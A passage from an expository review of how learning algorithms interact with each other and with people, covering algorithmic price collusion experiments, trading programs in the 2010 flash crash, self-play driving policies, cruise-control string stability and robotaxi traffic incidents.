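With two firms, replacing one person with an algorithm did not significantly change the price, but replacing both raised it almost to the monopoly level. People improved with practice, from an average of 2.14 in the first game to 2.84 in the third, but stayed well below 3.97. In markets with three firms, people had caught up with the algorithms by the third game.

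This is one of the few experiments to test an algorithm trained in self-play both with copies of itself and with people who know it is a machine. The algorithm colluded almost perfectly with its copies, and it colluded with people about as well as another person would. Werner did not train an algorithm with people for comparison, but he repeated the simulations using the human participants' data to set the initial table entries and got similar results. Self-play gradually overwrites these entries, so this is a weak test of what human data could add.

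The average price was 2.61, but people's strategies differed widely. Werner estimated that by the third game, 61 per cent of those facing one algorithm always cooperated with it at a price of 4, 10 per cent always charged 1, and 29 per cent alternated between 1 and 3. After both firms charge 1, the algorithm returns to 4, so a person who then charges 3 takes all the customers.

In a two-firm market, this trick earns 180 and 30 in turn, an average of 105, which is less than the 120 from cooperating. But it is more profitable than cooperating against two algorithms in a three-firm market, where it averages 100 (180 and 20 in turn) and cooperating earns 80. So self-play had produced a strategy that people could exploit. Werner also tried algorithms with longer punishments, which people could not exploit in this way. Prices were even lower with them, probably because people found their behaviour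 too complicated to follow.

When one algorithm faced two people, the price fell to 1.32. Both people had to charge 4 in the same round as the algorithm, or it would drop its price to 1 in the next. Most failed to coordinate and ended up always charging 1.

A more forgiving algorithm had the opposite effect in a similar market. In *Human-Algorithm Interaction*, Normann and Sternberg (2021) had 309 participants play in three-firm markets with only a high and a low price. In some markets, an algorithm set one firm's price. It started with the high price, then charged it again with a probability equal to the share of its rivals that had just done so. If only one of the two people charged the high price, the algorithm had an even chance of doing the same, while Werner's algorithm would have charged the competitive price.

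Normann and Sternberg told some participants whether an algorithm was present and told the others only that there was a 50 per cent chance of one. The table shows how often firms chose the high price in the middle rounds of the third and final game.

| What participants knew | Three people | Two people and an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm might be present | 22% | 51% |
| Whether an algorithm was present | 28% | 38% |

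The algorithm led to significantly more high prices overall. Among participants who knew for certain whether they faced an algorithm, the increase was not significant, but knowing had no significant effect either. The algorithm's behaviour seems to have mattered more than whether participants knew it was an algorithm, though a modest machine penalty could have gone undetected.

Participants who were unsure had to guess how likely it was that an algorithm was present. Their average guess was 58 per cent when there was none and 46 per cent when there was one. They apparently took cooperation as a sign that all their rivals were human.

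The firm that owned the algorithm earned less than the other two. A firm that kept charging the high price sold nothing whenever a rival undercut it. All three firms did better with an algorithm in the market, but each would prefer a rival to use it.

Firms in these experiments could not choose whether to use an algorithm, but participants in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) could. Some could hand over pricing at the start of each game, while others received recommendations that they could override. The algorithm was more collusive than people when it played against itself, yet prices in both groups were lower than when people set prices without the algorithm. Participants delegated between 45 and 86 per cent of the time, and did so more often when they could override the algorithm. How an algorithm behaves against copies of itself is therefore a poor guide to prices in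 markets where managers can choose when to use it.

### Games in which people cooperate more

Algorithms are not always better than people at sustaining cooperation. In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of Q-learning algorithms with pairs of people in 12 versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which differed in the reward for mutual cooperation and in how likely the game was to continue. They ran new experiments with 240 people for some versions and used earlier data for the rest.

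When the algorithms used learning settings like those of Calvano and colleagues, people cooperated more than the algorithms in all 12 versions of the game, and significantly more in eight. The gap was widest in the version with a 75 per cent chance of continuing and a medium reward, where people cooperated about 60 per cent of the time and algorithms less than 1 per cent. People start with a lifetime of experience in cooperating, whereas the algorithms have to discover by trial and error that it can be profitable.

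People mostly copied their partner's last move or stopped cooperating after a defection, while many algorithms learned to cooperate only after both players had defected. Two of these algorithms playing each other would therefore alternate between both cooperating and both defecting. A partner can easily exploit this strategy.

These results seem to conflict with Werner's finding that algorithms collude more than people in two-firm markets. Differences in how much the algorithms explored may explain part of the conflict. When Kasberger and colleagues let their algorithms explore about 50 times as much, the algorithms cooperated 2 to 4 percentage points more than people in the two versions with a 95 per cent chance of continuing and a medium or high reward. Werner's market had the same chance of continuing, and the algorithms in his two-firm markets explored far more than those in the main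 simulations by Calvano and colleagues.

Werner's pricing task was also harder for people than the prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, they had two choices and played up to 15 games. Werner's participants had to settle on one of six prices and played three games, although doubling the number of games did not change the result for two-firm markets. Algorithms may therefore have the greatest advantage where cooperation is worthwhile but people find it hard to coordinate.

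Kasberger and colleagues also found that the algorithms depend heavily on having a fixed partner. They trained algorithms in groups of ten, with each algorithm changing partners after every game, as people do in laboratory experiments. Cooperation stayed below 10 per cent except in the two versions mentioned above. The larger groups also trained for longer, which may account for some of the difference. So sellers who often face new competitors may have less to gain from such algorithms than two petrol stations that have faced each other for years.

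### Petrol stations and online sellers

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) studied German petrol stations. They identified stations that had adopted pricing algorithms and compared markets where one station used them with markets where all did. According to Werner's summary, prices in markets with two stations rose only when both had adopted an algorithm.

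This matches his laboratory results, where one algorithm left prices in two-firm markets almost unchanged but adding a second raised them sharply. It also helps to rule out other explanations. If algorithms raised prices only by predicting demand better, a station should be able to benefit even if its rival did not use one.

But two stations might also have bought software from the same supplier, and that software could raise prices without the algorithms having learned to collude. The researchers could not examine the algorithms because such software is usually proprietary. Werner notes that known petrol-pricing systems use neural networks trained on existing data, not algorithms that learn by competing with each other. If the German stations used similar systems, then machines can weaken competition even without being trained separately to interact with other machines.

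Many online sellers use much simpler programs. Calvano and colleagues cite a study of more than 1,600 best-selling products on Amazon, which found that over a third of vendors had automated their pricing in 2015. In a survey by Calzolari and Hanspach (2024), 27 per cent of pricing tools for online sellers were said to use self-learning algorithms, while 44 per cent of providers relied on simpler methods such as fixed rules.

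Fixed rules can still lead to collusion with a machine that learns. Normann and Sternberg describe work by Kastius and Schlosser (2021), in which a simple rule in effect trained a self-learning rival by charging a competitive price until the rival raised its own. A firm that lets its algorithm keep learning in the market therefore gives competitors some control over what the algorithm learns.

Language models can also set prices, and they start with knowledge from their training data. An earlier version of the paper by Kasberger and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in the same prisoner's dilemmas. Unlike people and Q-learning algorithms, GPT-3.5 did not adjust how much it cooperated when the reward or the chance that the game would continue changed. It is far behind current models, so this result is weak evidence of how they would set prices. A model trained on text about price wars may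 need very little practice to avoid one, which would make long training times a much smaller obstacle to collusion.

### Trading programs and the flash crash

Algorithms can learn much faster in financial markets than in shops. Calvano and colleagues note that trading algorithms could interact millions of times within days or even hours. They add that individual traders usually have less power over prices than sellers of goods, so results from pricing simulations do not carry over directly.

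High-frequency trading programs place large numbers of orders at great speed to profit from small price differences. Tsvetkova and colleagues report that these programs usually make markets work better by lowering the cost of trading and correcting temporary pricing errors, which reduces short-term price swings. But most react similarly to the same public information, so their trades are more closely correlated than people's.

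In the flash crash of May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. According to Tsvetkova and colleagues, trading programs made the crash worse by amplifying price swings, but did not cause it.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that a large sale lowers a share price by 1 per cent, and that trading programs respond to any fall by selling enough to cause a further fall 0.6 times as large. The price then falls by another 0.6 per cent, then 0.36 per cent, and so on. Although the programs did not make the first sale, they increase the total fall from 1 per cent to 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 per cent.

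If half of the programs used a different signal and did not respond, the factor would drop to 0.3 and the total price decline to about 1.4 per cent. Programs that bought when the price fell would reduce the decline further. A program's effect depends on how many others follow the same rule, so its developer cannot discover that effect by testing the program alone or on records of past trading. Tests with copies of the program could reveal the feedback, but only if they included a shock large enough to trigger it.

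Training the programs together would not necessarily prevent such a crash. If each program is rewarded for its own profit, it may learn to sell before the others, which would speed up the fall. Developers could instead penalise the programs for large price swings during training, but a firm that did this alone would bear the cost while its competitors shared the benefit. Regulators have therefore considered changing the market itself, for example by processing trades in batches so that the fastest programs lose their advantage.

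## Driving policies and cruise control in simulation and road tests

According to the 2024 proposal, driverless cars trained on human driving may fail to interact properly with each other. Researchers can test this safely in simulation, where they choose the other drivers on the road. The main difficulty is making those simulated drivers behave like real ones.

### Learning from recorded driving

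Much of the research uses the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of more than half a million traffic scenes from several US cities. Each scene lasts about nine seconds and records the position and speed of the road users ten times a second.

The recordings show where cars went, but not what their drivers did with the pedals and the wheel. In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) therefore used a model of how a car moves to calculate the acceleration and steering that would have produced each recorded movement. They rounded the results to 651 possible actions, then used behaviour cloning to train a policy to choose the human driver's action from what that driver could see.

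The researchers used only 200 scenes, or 30 minutes of driving, and copied only the car that made the recording, because its movements were the most accurately measured. A human was driving that car, but it carried Waymo's sensors, and some of the other drivers may have thought it was driverless. Even these records, therefore, may not show only humans interacting with humans.

The clone matched 97 to 99 per cent of the recorded actions. But when it drove in new scenes among replayed traffic, it reached its destination only 44 per cent of the time and collided 14 per cent of the time, probably because of the compounding errors described earlier.

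### Replayed traffic and traffic that reacts

Replayed traffic does not react to the policy. If the policy brakes earlier than the original driver did, the car behind runs into it. If it waits where the original driver went, the other cars carry on as if it had gone. A replay therefore can't show whether another driver would have given way, or would have noticed the policy's caution and cut in. Montali, Lambert and colleagues write in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023) that replay makes drivers look far more aggressive than they are, because the replayed cars never change course for anyone.

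The usual alternative is a rule. In the Intelligent Driver Model, a car's acceleration is

a · [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²].

Here a is the maximum acceleration, v the car's speed, v₀ its desired speed, s the gap to the car ahead and s* its desired safe gap. The exponent δ is usually 4. On an empty road at half the desired speed, the car accelerates at about 94 per cent of the maximum. Once the gap shrinks to s*, the last term equals 1 and the car slows down. Montali and colleagues consider such cars too accommodating. A policy trained among them may learn that it can safely pull out in front of anyone.

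Waymo started its Sim Agents Challenge in 2023 to encourage something in between. Entrants receive 1.1 seconds of a real scene with up to 128 road users and submit 32 different simulations of the next 8 seconds. Every tenth of a second, each simulated road user has to take account of what the others have just done.

The organisers compare the 32 simulated outcomes with what really happened on nine measures, including speed, distance to the nearest object and collisions. The score reflects how probable the real outcome was according to the simulations. Submitting the real outcome would score 0.722. The best entry in 2023 scored 0.645, while a simulation in which everyone kept their last speed and direction scored 0.287.

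A high score shows that simulated drivers behave as people did around a car with a human driver, but not that they would react realistically to a driverless car, for instance by cutting in as the Austin driver does. Entrants also simulate the autonomous car themselves, so the challenge does not test how their simulated drivers respond to an unfamiliar policy. Montali and colleagues suggest adding such a test.

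### Self-play without human driving

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple (2025) trained a driving policy entirely by self-play in a simulator called Gigaflow. The policy did well in scenes taken from real traffic although it had never seen human driving data, which suggests that driving among people doesn't require such data. It drove 1.6 billion km, equivalent to about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The computing cost less than 5 dollars per million km, or under 8,000 dollars in total.

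A single neural network controlled every road user, from lorries to pedestrians, with up to 150 in each simulated world. They travelled to random destinations on distorted versions of eight artificial maps. The reward had nine terms. Agents gained a point for reaching a destination and lost points for collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration, reversing and crossing a stop line at a red light. Smaller terms encouraged them to keep to their lane, make progress and not waste time.

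For a collision at v metres per second, the penalty was α + 0.1v. The simulator drew α at random between 0 and 3 for each agent, so some drove recklessly and others carefully, and it varied most of the other weights too. Each agent had access to its own weights but not to any other agent's, so it could not rely on an approaching car to stop. The researchers also had up to 5 per cent of agents occasionally fail to see other vehicles and up to 10 per cent brake suddenly for no reason. Although all the agents were copies of the same network, they trained with partners that behaved in many different ways, much as in Fictitious Co-Play.

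The researchers then tested one policy on three benchmarks without further training. Scores range from 0 to 100, and the researchers devised the Waymax score themselves.

| Benchmark | Other traffic | Best earlier score | Apple's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, average of three sets of routes | Programmed cars and pedestrians | 88.3 | 94.7 |
| nuPlan | Rule-based cars, replayed pedestrians | 92.2 | 93.8 |
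| Waymax | Rule-based cars on recorded paths | 94.3 | 99.2 |

On Waymax, Apple's policy collided in 0.4 per cent of scenes, compared with 4.6 per cent for an earlier policy cloned from human driving. The researchers examined all 187 of its collisions and judged that it could have avoided only five. In most of the rest, a rule-based car had driven into the car it controlled, or the scene had begun with two road users already touching.

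These results seriously challenge the view that a car needs human data to drive well among people. The policy succeeded partly because the researchers supplied human conventions in other ways. The map gives the direction of each lane, and the reward penalises driving against it, so the policy doesn't have to infer which side of the road people use. This also allowed it to handle nuPlan's mixture of left-hand and right-hand traffic. Self-play agents in Overcooked were given no equivalent information about which way people would go around the kitchen.

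In nuPlan and Waymax, the starting positions came from real traffic, but versions of the Intelligent Driver Model controlled the other cars. No driver in these tests was a person or a model fitted to human driving, and none could learn to take advantage of the policy. The policy received the positions and speeds of nearby road users directly instead of inferring them from camera images, and it never drove a real car.

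A separate test, the Sim Agents Challenge, compared the driving policy with human behaviour. The policy scored 0.62, more than several models trained on human driving but less than the best, which scored about 0.66. Even a simulation in which nobody moves scores 0.50.

The policy averaged 3 million km between incidents in traffic made up only of cautious copies of itself. US drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, but they share the road with people who drive differently from them. The comparison therefore doesn't show how safe the policy would be in mixed traffic.

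### When the other cars are not copies

Later work suggests that Apple's policy succeeded because of the variety of its partners as well as the amount of driving. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained a policy by self-play for 100 billion steps with a simple, fixed reward. The policy caused almost no collisions among copies of itself but about ten times as many among cars that followed the Intelligent Driver Model. More training did not steadily reduce the collisions with those cars, and a more detailed reward gave the same pattern.

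Distelzweig and colleagues regard Apple's randomly varied rewards as an effective but resource-intensive solution. Their own method needs fewer resources and combines learning with rules. A rule-based planner drives as long as at least one of its 15 candidate plans is acceptable, and the self-play policy takes over when none is. In 1,000 difficult scenes, this hybrid scored higher than its rivals with seven of eight kinds of traffic. With the eighth, traffic controlled by copies of the self-play policy, that policy alone scored slightly higher.

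*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to build on Apple's method for use in Tartu, Estonia. The resulting policies fell short of Apple's on the benchmarks, probably in part because they ignored stop signs and relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. One would expect such reliance from policies that practised only with copies of themselves.

### Half an hour of human driving

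Human-regularised training can teach driving policies conventions that the reward doesn't include. Cornelisse and Vinitsky combined it with self-play, using the clone described above as the human policy. The only reward was for reaching the destination. The table shows results in 10,000 scenes that the policies had not trained on.

| Policy | Collided among copies | Collided in replayed traffic | Reached destination in replayed traffic |
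|---|---|---|---|
| Clone of human driving | 14.1% | 14.4% | 44.0% |
| Self-play | 8.9% | 27.3% | 67.4% |
| Human-regularised self-play | 6.4% | 14.7% | 76.3% |
| Human-regularised, trained in replayed traffic | 10.3% | 11.4% | 72.7% |

The 3 per cent collision rate in the abstract comes from the training scenes, with copies driving all the other cars. In new scenes with replayed drivers, the rate was nearly five times as high. Some of those collisions were unavoidable because the replayed drivers could not react.

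The policy trained by ordinary self-play had three times as many collisions with replayed people as with copies of itself, and the half hour of human driving removed most of that gap. It also made the driving look more human. In the training scenes, the resulting policy's paths were about 60 per cent closer to the recorded ones than ordinary self-play's were, though its rate of reaching destinations was about 1 percentage point lower.

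*SPACeR* (2025) replaced the small clone with a large model of human driving and reported results competitive with the best imitation methods. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) instead kept the clone small and increased the self-play from 140 million to 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving. This took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. The policies gained a point for reaching their destination and lost one for colliding or leaving the road.

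For comparison, the researchers trained SMART, a leading imitation model, on different amounts of human driving. In replayed traffic, they counted only collisions that the policy caused, not those in which a replayed car hit it from behind.

| Training method | Human driving used | Collisions among copies | At-fault collisions in replayed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 30 minutes | 9.5% | 12.5% |
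| Imitation | 52 days | 6.1% | 1.6% |
| Self-play | None | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Human-regularised self-play | 30 minutes | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Human-regularised self-play | 30 hours | 0.0% | 0.8% |

The imitation results support the warning in the 2024 proposal. SMART, which was trained on 52 days of human driving, rarely caused a collision with people replayed from recordings, but its copies collided with each other in 6 per cent of scenes. Self-play almost eliminated collisions between copies.

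Adding thirty minutes of human driving data to self-play cut at-fault collisions in replayed traffic by two thirds, and 60 times as much data brought no further improvement. A few examples seem to be enough for self-play to settle on human conventions, as a few recorded moves were in the simulated grid described earlier. The remaining collisions were also milder. Only 2 per cent changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 mph, compared with 23 per cent for self-play without human data.

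Human data raised the self-play policy's score on the Sim Agents Challenge realism metric from 0.680 to 0.725. SMART scored higher, at 0.755, but caused more collisions, so the policy that drives most like people is not necessarily the safest.

The benefit of the human data is smaller if one counts every kind of failure. With 30 minutes of human data, the policy left the road in 1.4 per cent of replayed scenes, up from 0.6 per cent without it. The share of scenes completed without mishap therefore hardly changed, at 96.8 per cent compared with 96.7. In the 200 hardest scenes, human-regularised policies still caused collisions 2.1 to 2.8 per cent of the time.

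Both experiments also varied the training partner directly. In the 2026 experiment, agents trained in replayed traffic caused collisions in that traffic 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of the time, less often than any self-play policy. When they drove among copies of themselves, their rate was 0.8 to 1.2 per cent, well above that of human-regularised self-play. The last two rows of the 2024 table show the same reversal. Agents did best with the kind of partner they had trained with, as expected if separate training helps. But replayed cars never react, so these agents may have learned to avoid recorded cars without getting better at dealing with people.

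The human-regularised policy keeps a greater distance from other cars, avoids cutting in and gives way at junctions. It finishes a scene in 6.4 seconds on average, compared with 3.8 for the policy without human data. Real drivers, unlike recorded ones, could learn to take advantage of such a considerate car. Cornelisse and colleagues accept that results with replayed and rule-based drivers may not carry over to the road.

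Other researchers continue to work without human driving records. According to *TerraZero* (2026), human regularisation ties a policy to the logged driving and stops self-play from exploring freely beyond it. *SHRED* (2026) gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians their own rewards, goals and ways of moving to make the simulated traffic more varied. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) addresses one of the gaps in Apple's work by adapting self-play policies to real sensor data.

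### Small changes of speed in a long line

All these tests cover single encounters lasting a few seconds. Cars that handle every encounter safely can still cause a jam together, because each one passes its changes of speed on to the car behind.

When a driver slows slightly, the next driver notices after a delay and may have to brake harder to restore the gap. A line of cars is string stable if such a disturbance fades as it travels back along the line, so each car must avoid amplifying the speed changes of the one ahead. If every car multiplies a dip in speed by g, a dip of d becomes d · gⁿ after n cars.

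Suppose the leading car slows by 1 m/s and each follower slows by 10 per cent more than the car ahead. The first follower slows by 1.1 m/s, the second by 1.21 m/s, the tenth by about 2.6 m/s and the twentieth by about 6.7 m/s. If each follower instead slowed by 10 per cent less than the car ahead, the tenth would slow by only about 0.35 m/s. The occupants of any one car would hardly notice the difference between these two kinds of follower, and a test with two cars could easily miss it.

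Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested systems that keep a car at a set distance behind the one in front. They approximated each system by the rule

acceleration = k₁ · (s − η − Tv) + k₂ · (u − v),

where s is the gap, η the gap the car keeps when stationary, T the time gap it aims for, v its speed and u the speed of the car ahead. The constants k₁ and k₂ set how strongly it reacts to a wrong gap and to a difference in speed. The full model also includes a sensor delay. Without the delay, a line of such cars is string stable if

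k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2.

With T = 1.5 seconds and both constants at 0.2, the left side is only 1.05, so the cars amplify some disturbances. Increasing the time gap to about 2.3 seconds would prevent this, but fewer cars would fit on the road. Raising k₂ to about 0.52 would also work, but the cars would react more sharply to every change of speed ahead.

Gunter and colleagues drove more than 1,200 miles in seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers. All seven cruise control systems were string unstable. The researchers then put seven identical cars in a line behind a leading car, which slowed by 6 mph. The dip in speed grew to 25 mph by the end of the line, and the last car's cruise control switched itself off. If all seven cars contributed equally, each one amplified the dip by about 23 per cent.

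*Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier test of one luxury electric car from 2015. The car's adaptive cruise control was also string unstable, although simulations suggested that moderately long lines of these cars would still damp some disturbances.

Engineers designed these controllers by hand and did not train them on human data, so they illustrate only the machine-machine problem and are not evidence that human data cause it. A manufacturer can also remedy the problem without training, by choosing different constants. But a manufacturer who tests a car only behind a human driver may never find out that its cars behave badly when they follow one another. People also amplify each other's speed changes, so a policy cloned from human driving could learn the same fault.

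### Controlled cars among human drivers

A controlled car can also reduce the stop-and-go waves that human drivers create. Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, tested this with 21 or 22 cars on a circular track 260 metres long, where such waves can form even though nothing blocks the road. A single controlled car, less than 5 per cent of the traffic, eliminated them.

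Generally, the controlled car holds a steadier speed instead of copying every stop and start of the car ahead. It lets the gap in front of it grow and shrink, so the drivers behind have less to react to. The car helps people by driving differently from them, so it would not learn to do this by copying their driving.

A ring of cars is much simpler than a motorway, where drivers can change lanes to fill a gap. So in November 2022, a research consortium called CIRCLES tested 100 partly automated cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) reports that more than 150 trained drivers drove the cars during the morning rush hour on five days. The team tried some controllers based on mathematical models of traffic and others developed with AI. Almost 300 cameras along the road recorded the surrounding traffic.

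In *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023), Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues report that speeds varied less over time and between vehicles behind one of these cars, which was driving in one of the four lanes. This is better evidence about ordinary traffic than the ring test, but open-road conditions change from minute to minute, so it is harder to know how the traffic would have moved without the controlled car.

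Such driving mostly benefits people in the vehicles behind. A policy rewarded only for its own safe and quick arrival, like those in the self-play experiments, is unlikely to learn it, even if it trains in realistic human traffic. Developers who want cars to smooth traffic would have to include the speeds of the vehicles behind in the reward.

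## What driverless cars in service have shown

The proposal's warning about traffic jams is based on a single event. On the night of 16 to 17 September 2023, about 20 driverless taxis owned by Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors, blocked San Gabriel Street in Austin, near the University of Texas. *A new sociology of humans and machines* cites only a Mail Online article about the jam, and the article's headline mentions that Cruise blamed pedestrian traffic.

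### The Austin gridlock

According to The Drive's *Cruise Robotaxis Cause Austin Street Gridlock Due to ‘Heavy’ Pedestrian Traffic*, some of the cars had moved into the oncoming lane, and two stood facing each other. In Fox 7 Austin's *Autonomous vehicles cause chaotic scene in West Campus*, a resident described cars sideways in the street as they tried to get around one another.

Cruise gave its fullest explanation in Electrek's *Cruise’s robotaxis created a traffic jam in Austin, here’s what went wrong*. Demand for rides was high in an area crowded with pedestrians and cars. There were few north-south routes through the city at the time, and a detour sent the taxis to the same narrow street. One car got stuck in a junction halfway through a turn and blocked traffic in three directions. More taxis kept arriving to meet the demand, and staff could not reroute them quickly enough. Eventually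 all the cars drove away autonomously.

A month later, Cruise's Austin manager told a city commission that the cars had stopped after detecting many pedestrians leaving a football game (Bent, 2023, *Self-driving car company Cruise pauses operations*). The Drive pointed out that the footage shows few people nearby. The crowd may have left before anyone started filming, but only Cruise had the records to check.

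Training on human driving can be blamed only if the cars are known to have learned mainly from it, and Cruise's job adverts suggest a mixture of methods. *Staff Machine Learning Engineer, Prediction* mentions both imitation and reinforcement learning, using road data and simulation. *Staff ML Engineer, Planning* describes the software that made driving decisions as a blend of machine learning, robotics and physics methods. It is unclear from either advert whether the cars practised with copies of themselves.

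The cars' reactions to each other would also have to be the main cause of the jam, but Cruise's account points to routing. Twenty human taxi drivers sent down one narrow street might have jammed it too, although they could have waved each other through, or seen the queue and turned off earlier. Routing had already concentrated Cruise's cars elsewhere in Austin. The Drive reports that residents of small streets had seen as many as 25 of them in 20 minutes, because the company kept its slow cars off faster roads. After the jam, Cruise said expanding the area where its cars could drive would help spread them out.

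The two cars facing each other fit the proposal's warning better than the whole jam does. So does an incident that weekend, which a student, Matthew Seiler, described to Fox 7 Austin. His Cruise taxi met another in a street too narrow for both, and neither moved until one backed up. Seiler thought staff had made it do so. Self-play might have exposed such a deadlock before the cars went into service, but so might a simple test with two cars in a narrow street.

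The Austin event is therefore weak evidence for separate training. It is better evidence that a company can cause a jam by sending many cars to one place without a way for them to coordinate.

Cruise's explanation also deserves some caution, because the company had changed its account of a similar jam a month earlier. In August 2023, as many as 10 of its cars blocked two streets in San Francisco's North Beach district for 15 minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Francisco’s North Beach streets clogged as long line of Cruise robotaxis* (2023). Cruise first blamed poor connectivity caused by a large event. In the company's later version, reported in KTVU's *Outside Lands not to blame* (2023), a pedestrian deliberately obstructed the first car, which stopped to wait for instructions from a remote adviser. Other Cruise cars queued behind it, and limited bandwidth delayed the advice.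 If this is right, a person's behaviour towards one machine started the jam, and the other machines lengthened it.

### Driverless cars meeting each other

The clearest case of a behaviour that made sense around people but not around machines is the honking of Waymo cars at a San Francisco depot. In 2024 Randol White, who lived next to the depot, complained that the cars had been honking at each other at all hours for two weeks. Waymo acknowledged in the Los Angeles Times' *Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking* that its cars "may briefly honk" in its parking lots, and said it had found the cause and was working on a fix.

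Engadget's *Waymo director says the company's cars won't honk at each other anymore* reports that a neighbour's livestream still caught cars honking at 4 a.m. after the first fix. Vishay Nihalani, a Waymo director, then joined the livestream and explained that the company had given the cars a honking feature to avoid collisions on public roads, but had never intended it for cars idling in a parking lot. By then, Waymo had updated the cars again.

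A horn warns people who have not noticed a car. In the depot, many cars manoeuvred close together, so they kept triggering the horn feature even though there were no drivers to warn. But Nihalani described a feature that engineers had added deliberately, not one the cars had learned from records of human driving, so Waymo seems to have needed a better rule for parking lots rather than a separately trained policy.

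In Atlanta in 2026, residents of Battleview Drive filmed empty Waymos driving into their cul-de-sac one after another, turning round and leaving. One neighbour told WSB-TV that 50 had come through between six and seven one morning (*Empty Waymos invade Atlanta neighborhood, circle cul-de-sac for hours with no passengers*). When a resident put a child-safety sign in the road, it blocked the cars, and eight of them got stuck trying to turn round. BGR's *Driverless Waymo Taxis Are Bugging Out In Atlanta* puts that number at a dozen or more. WSB-TV's reporter, visiting around mid-morning, saw only one Waymo, with a person in the driver's seat.

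In Fox News's *Waymo driverless cars overrun Atlanta neighborhood, circling cul-de-sacs and alarming families*, Waymo said that it positions cars where people often hail them and that it had worked with its fleet partner to fix the "routing behavior". Waymo did not say what that behaviour was, according to Fox 5 Atlanta's *Why a fleet of self-driving Waymo SUVs flooded a quiet Atlanta street*. Most likely, the same routing instructions sent many cars to the same place. Each car could apparently handle the cul-de-sac until the sign went up, so training the cars to drive among each other would at most have helped them clear the queue.

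A standoff in Miami Beach looks more like a failure between two driving policies. Miami New Times describes a 21-second video, posted in 2026, in which two Waymos stand still at a junction while traffic builds up behind one of them. One then turns right, and the other drivers can move again. The date of the encounter is unclear, and Waymo did not immediately respond to the newspaper.

The person filming assumed that each car was waiting for the other. That would match the earlier calculation, in which two cars that always wait never clear a junction. But the video does not show what either car had detected, how long they had been there, or whether a remote adviser helped. If they were waiting for each other, something led one of them to move first, perhaps a time limit or a small difference in what they detected.

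In December 2025, two Waymos ended up touching on a one-way, dead-end street in San Francisco, and a third stopped nearby. The three cars kept residents from driving out. SFist's *Two Waymos Appear to Collide In SF, Then Cause Traffic Jam* (2025) notes that nobody had proved a collision and any impact must have been slight. One car played a message saying it could not move but help was on the way. According to Jalopnik's *Waymo Three Way Is Not As Thrilling At It Sounds*, the street cleared only after a Waymo employee arrived and one car backed out.

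If the cars did touch, at least one of them misjudged another's movement, which is a more serious failure than waiting too long. They may have been designed to stay still afterwards, since a company has good reason not to move a car after a crash until someone has checked it. Human drivers following the same rule would block the street for only a few minutes while they got out and talked, but three empty cars block it until staff arrive.

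### Stoppages with other main causes

Larger stoppages have had causes unrelated to driverless cars meeting each other. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic signals went dark and many Waymos stopped at the junctions. In a filing to California regulators, Waymo counted 1,593 stops in the affected area during the worst of the outage. Each lasted at least two minutes, and the car needed outside help, such as advice from remote staff, to proceed. In more than 96 per cent of the stops, the car then drove on autonomously. Staff had to retrieve the car in the others, which numbered fewer than 64.

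The darkened signals were the main cause, but the cars' similarity probably made the effect worse. Some human drivers treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop and others push through, so traffic keeps moving, though not always safely. If one car's software makes it stop and ask for help, every car with that software is likely to do the same. The company then needs enough remote staff to answer hundreds of requests at once, far more than on an ordinary day. Roy (2025) reports in *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* that experts called for regulation of these remote operations and that Waymo was updating its whole fleet.

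On 4 July 2026, crowds leaving San Francisco's fireworks, heavy traffic and unexpected road closures trapped about a dozen Waymos, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*. Some ran out of battery. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes lines of stopped Waymos, some with passengers stranded inside, and angry motorists who got out to shout at drivers but found the cars had none. It took several hours to clear the cars. The jam would probably have happened without any Waymos, since people were stuck in it too, but the cars with flat batteries made it harder to clear.

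A smaller case suggests how one fault can repeat across a fleet. In March 2026, residents of Culver City, California, told Fox 11 Los Angeles that Waymos kept getting stuck on the same right turn over several days (*Rogue Waymo causing traffic jams in Culver City*). A person who struggled with that turn would hold up traffic once, but every Waymo that came along could make the same mistake. Nobody outside the company knows whether the road layout, the pedestrians or the signals caused the problem.

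Simulating several hundred copies of a car during a signal outage would show the streets filling up and the queue for remote help growing, while simulating one car might show only a cautious stop of a few minutes. Training with other machines would still not teach a car what to do at a dark traffic signal.

### How people treat driverless cars

People may also learn to exploit the cars' caution. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) analyses the encounter between a pedestrian and a car as a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way but would rather yield than collide. Even with the right of way, pedestrians usually yield to human drivers, because the driver might be drunk or distracted. A driverless car is neither, so a pedestrian who steps out early enough for it to stop can count on it to do so.

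An example with invented numbers shows how sharply behaviour could change. Suppose that crossing at once is worth 1 to a pedestrian, waiting is worth 0, and being hit costs 10,000. If the car fails to stop with probability p, stepping out is worth
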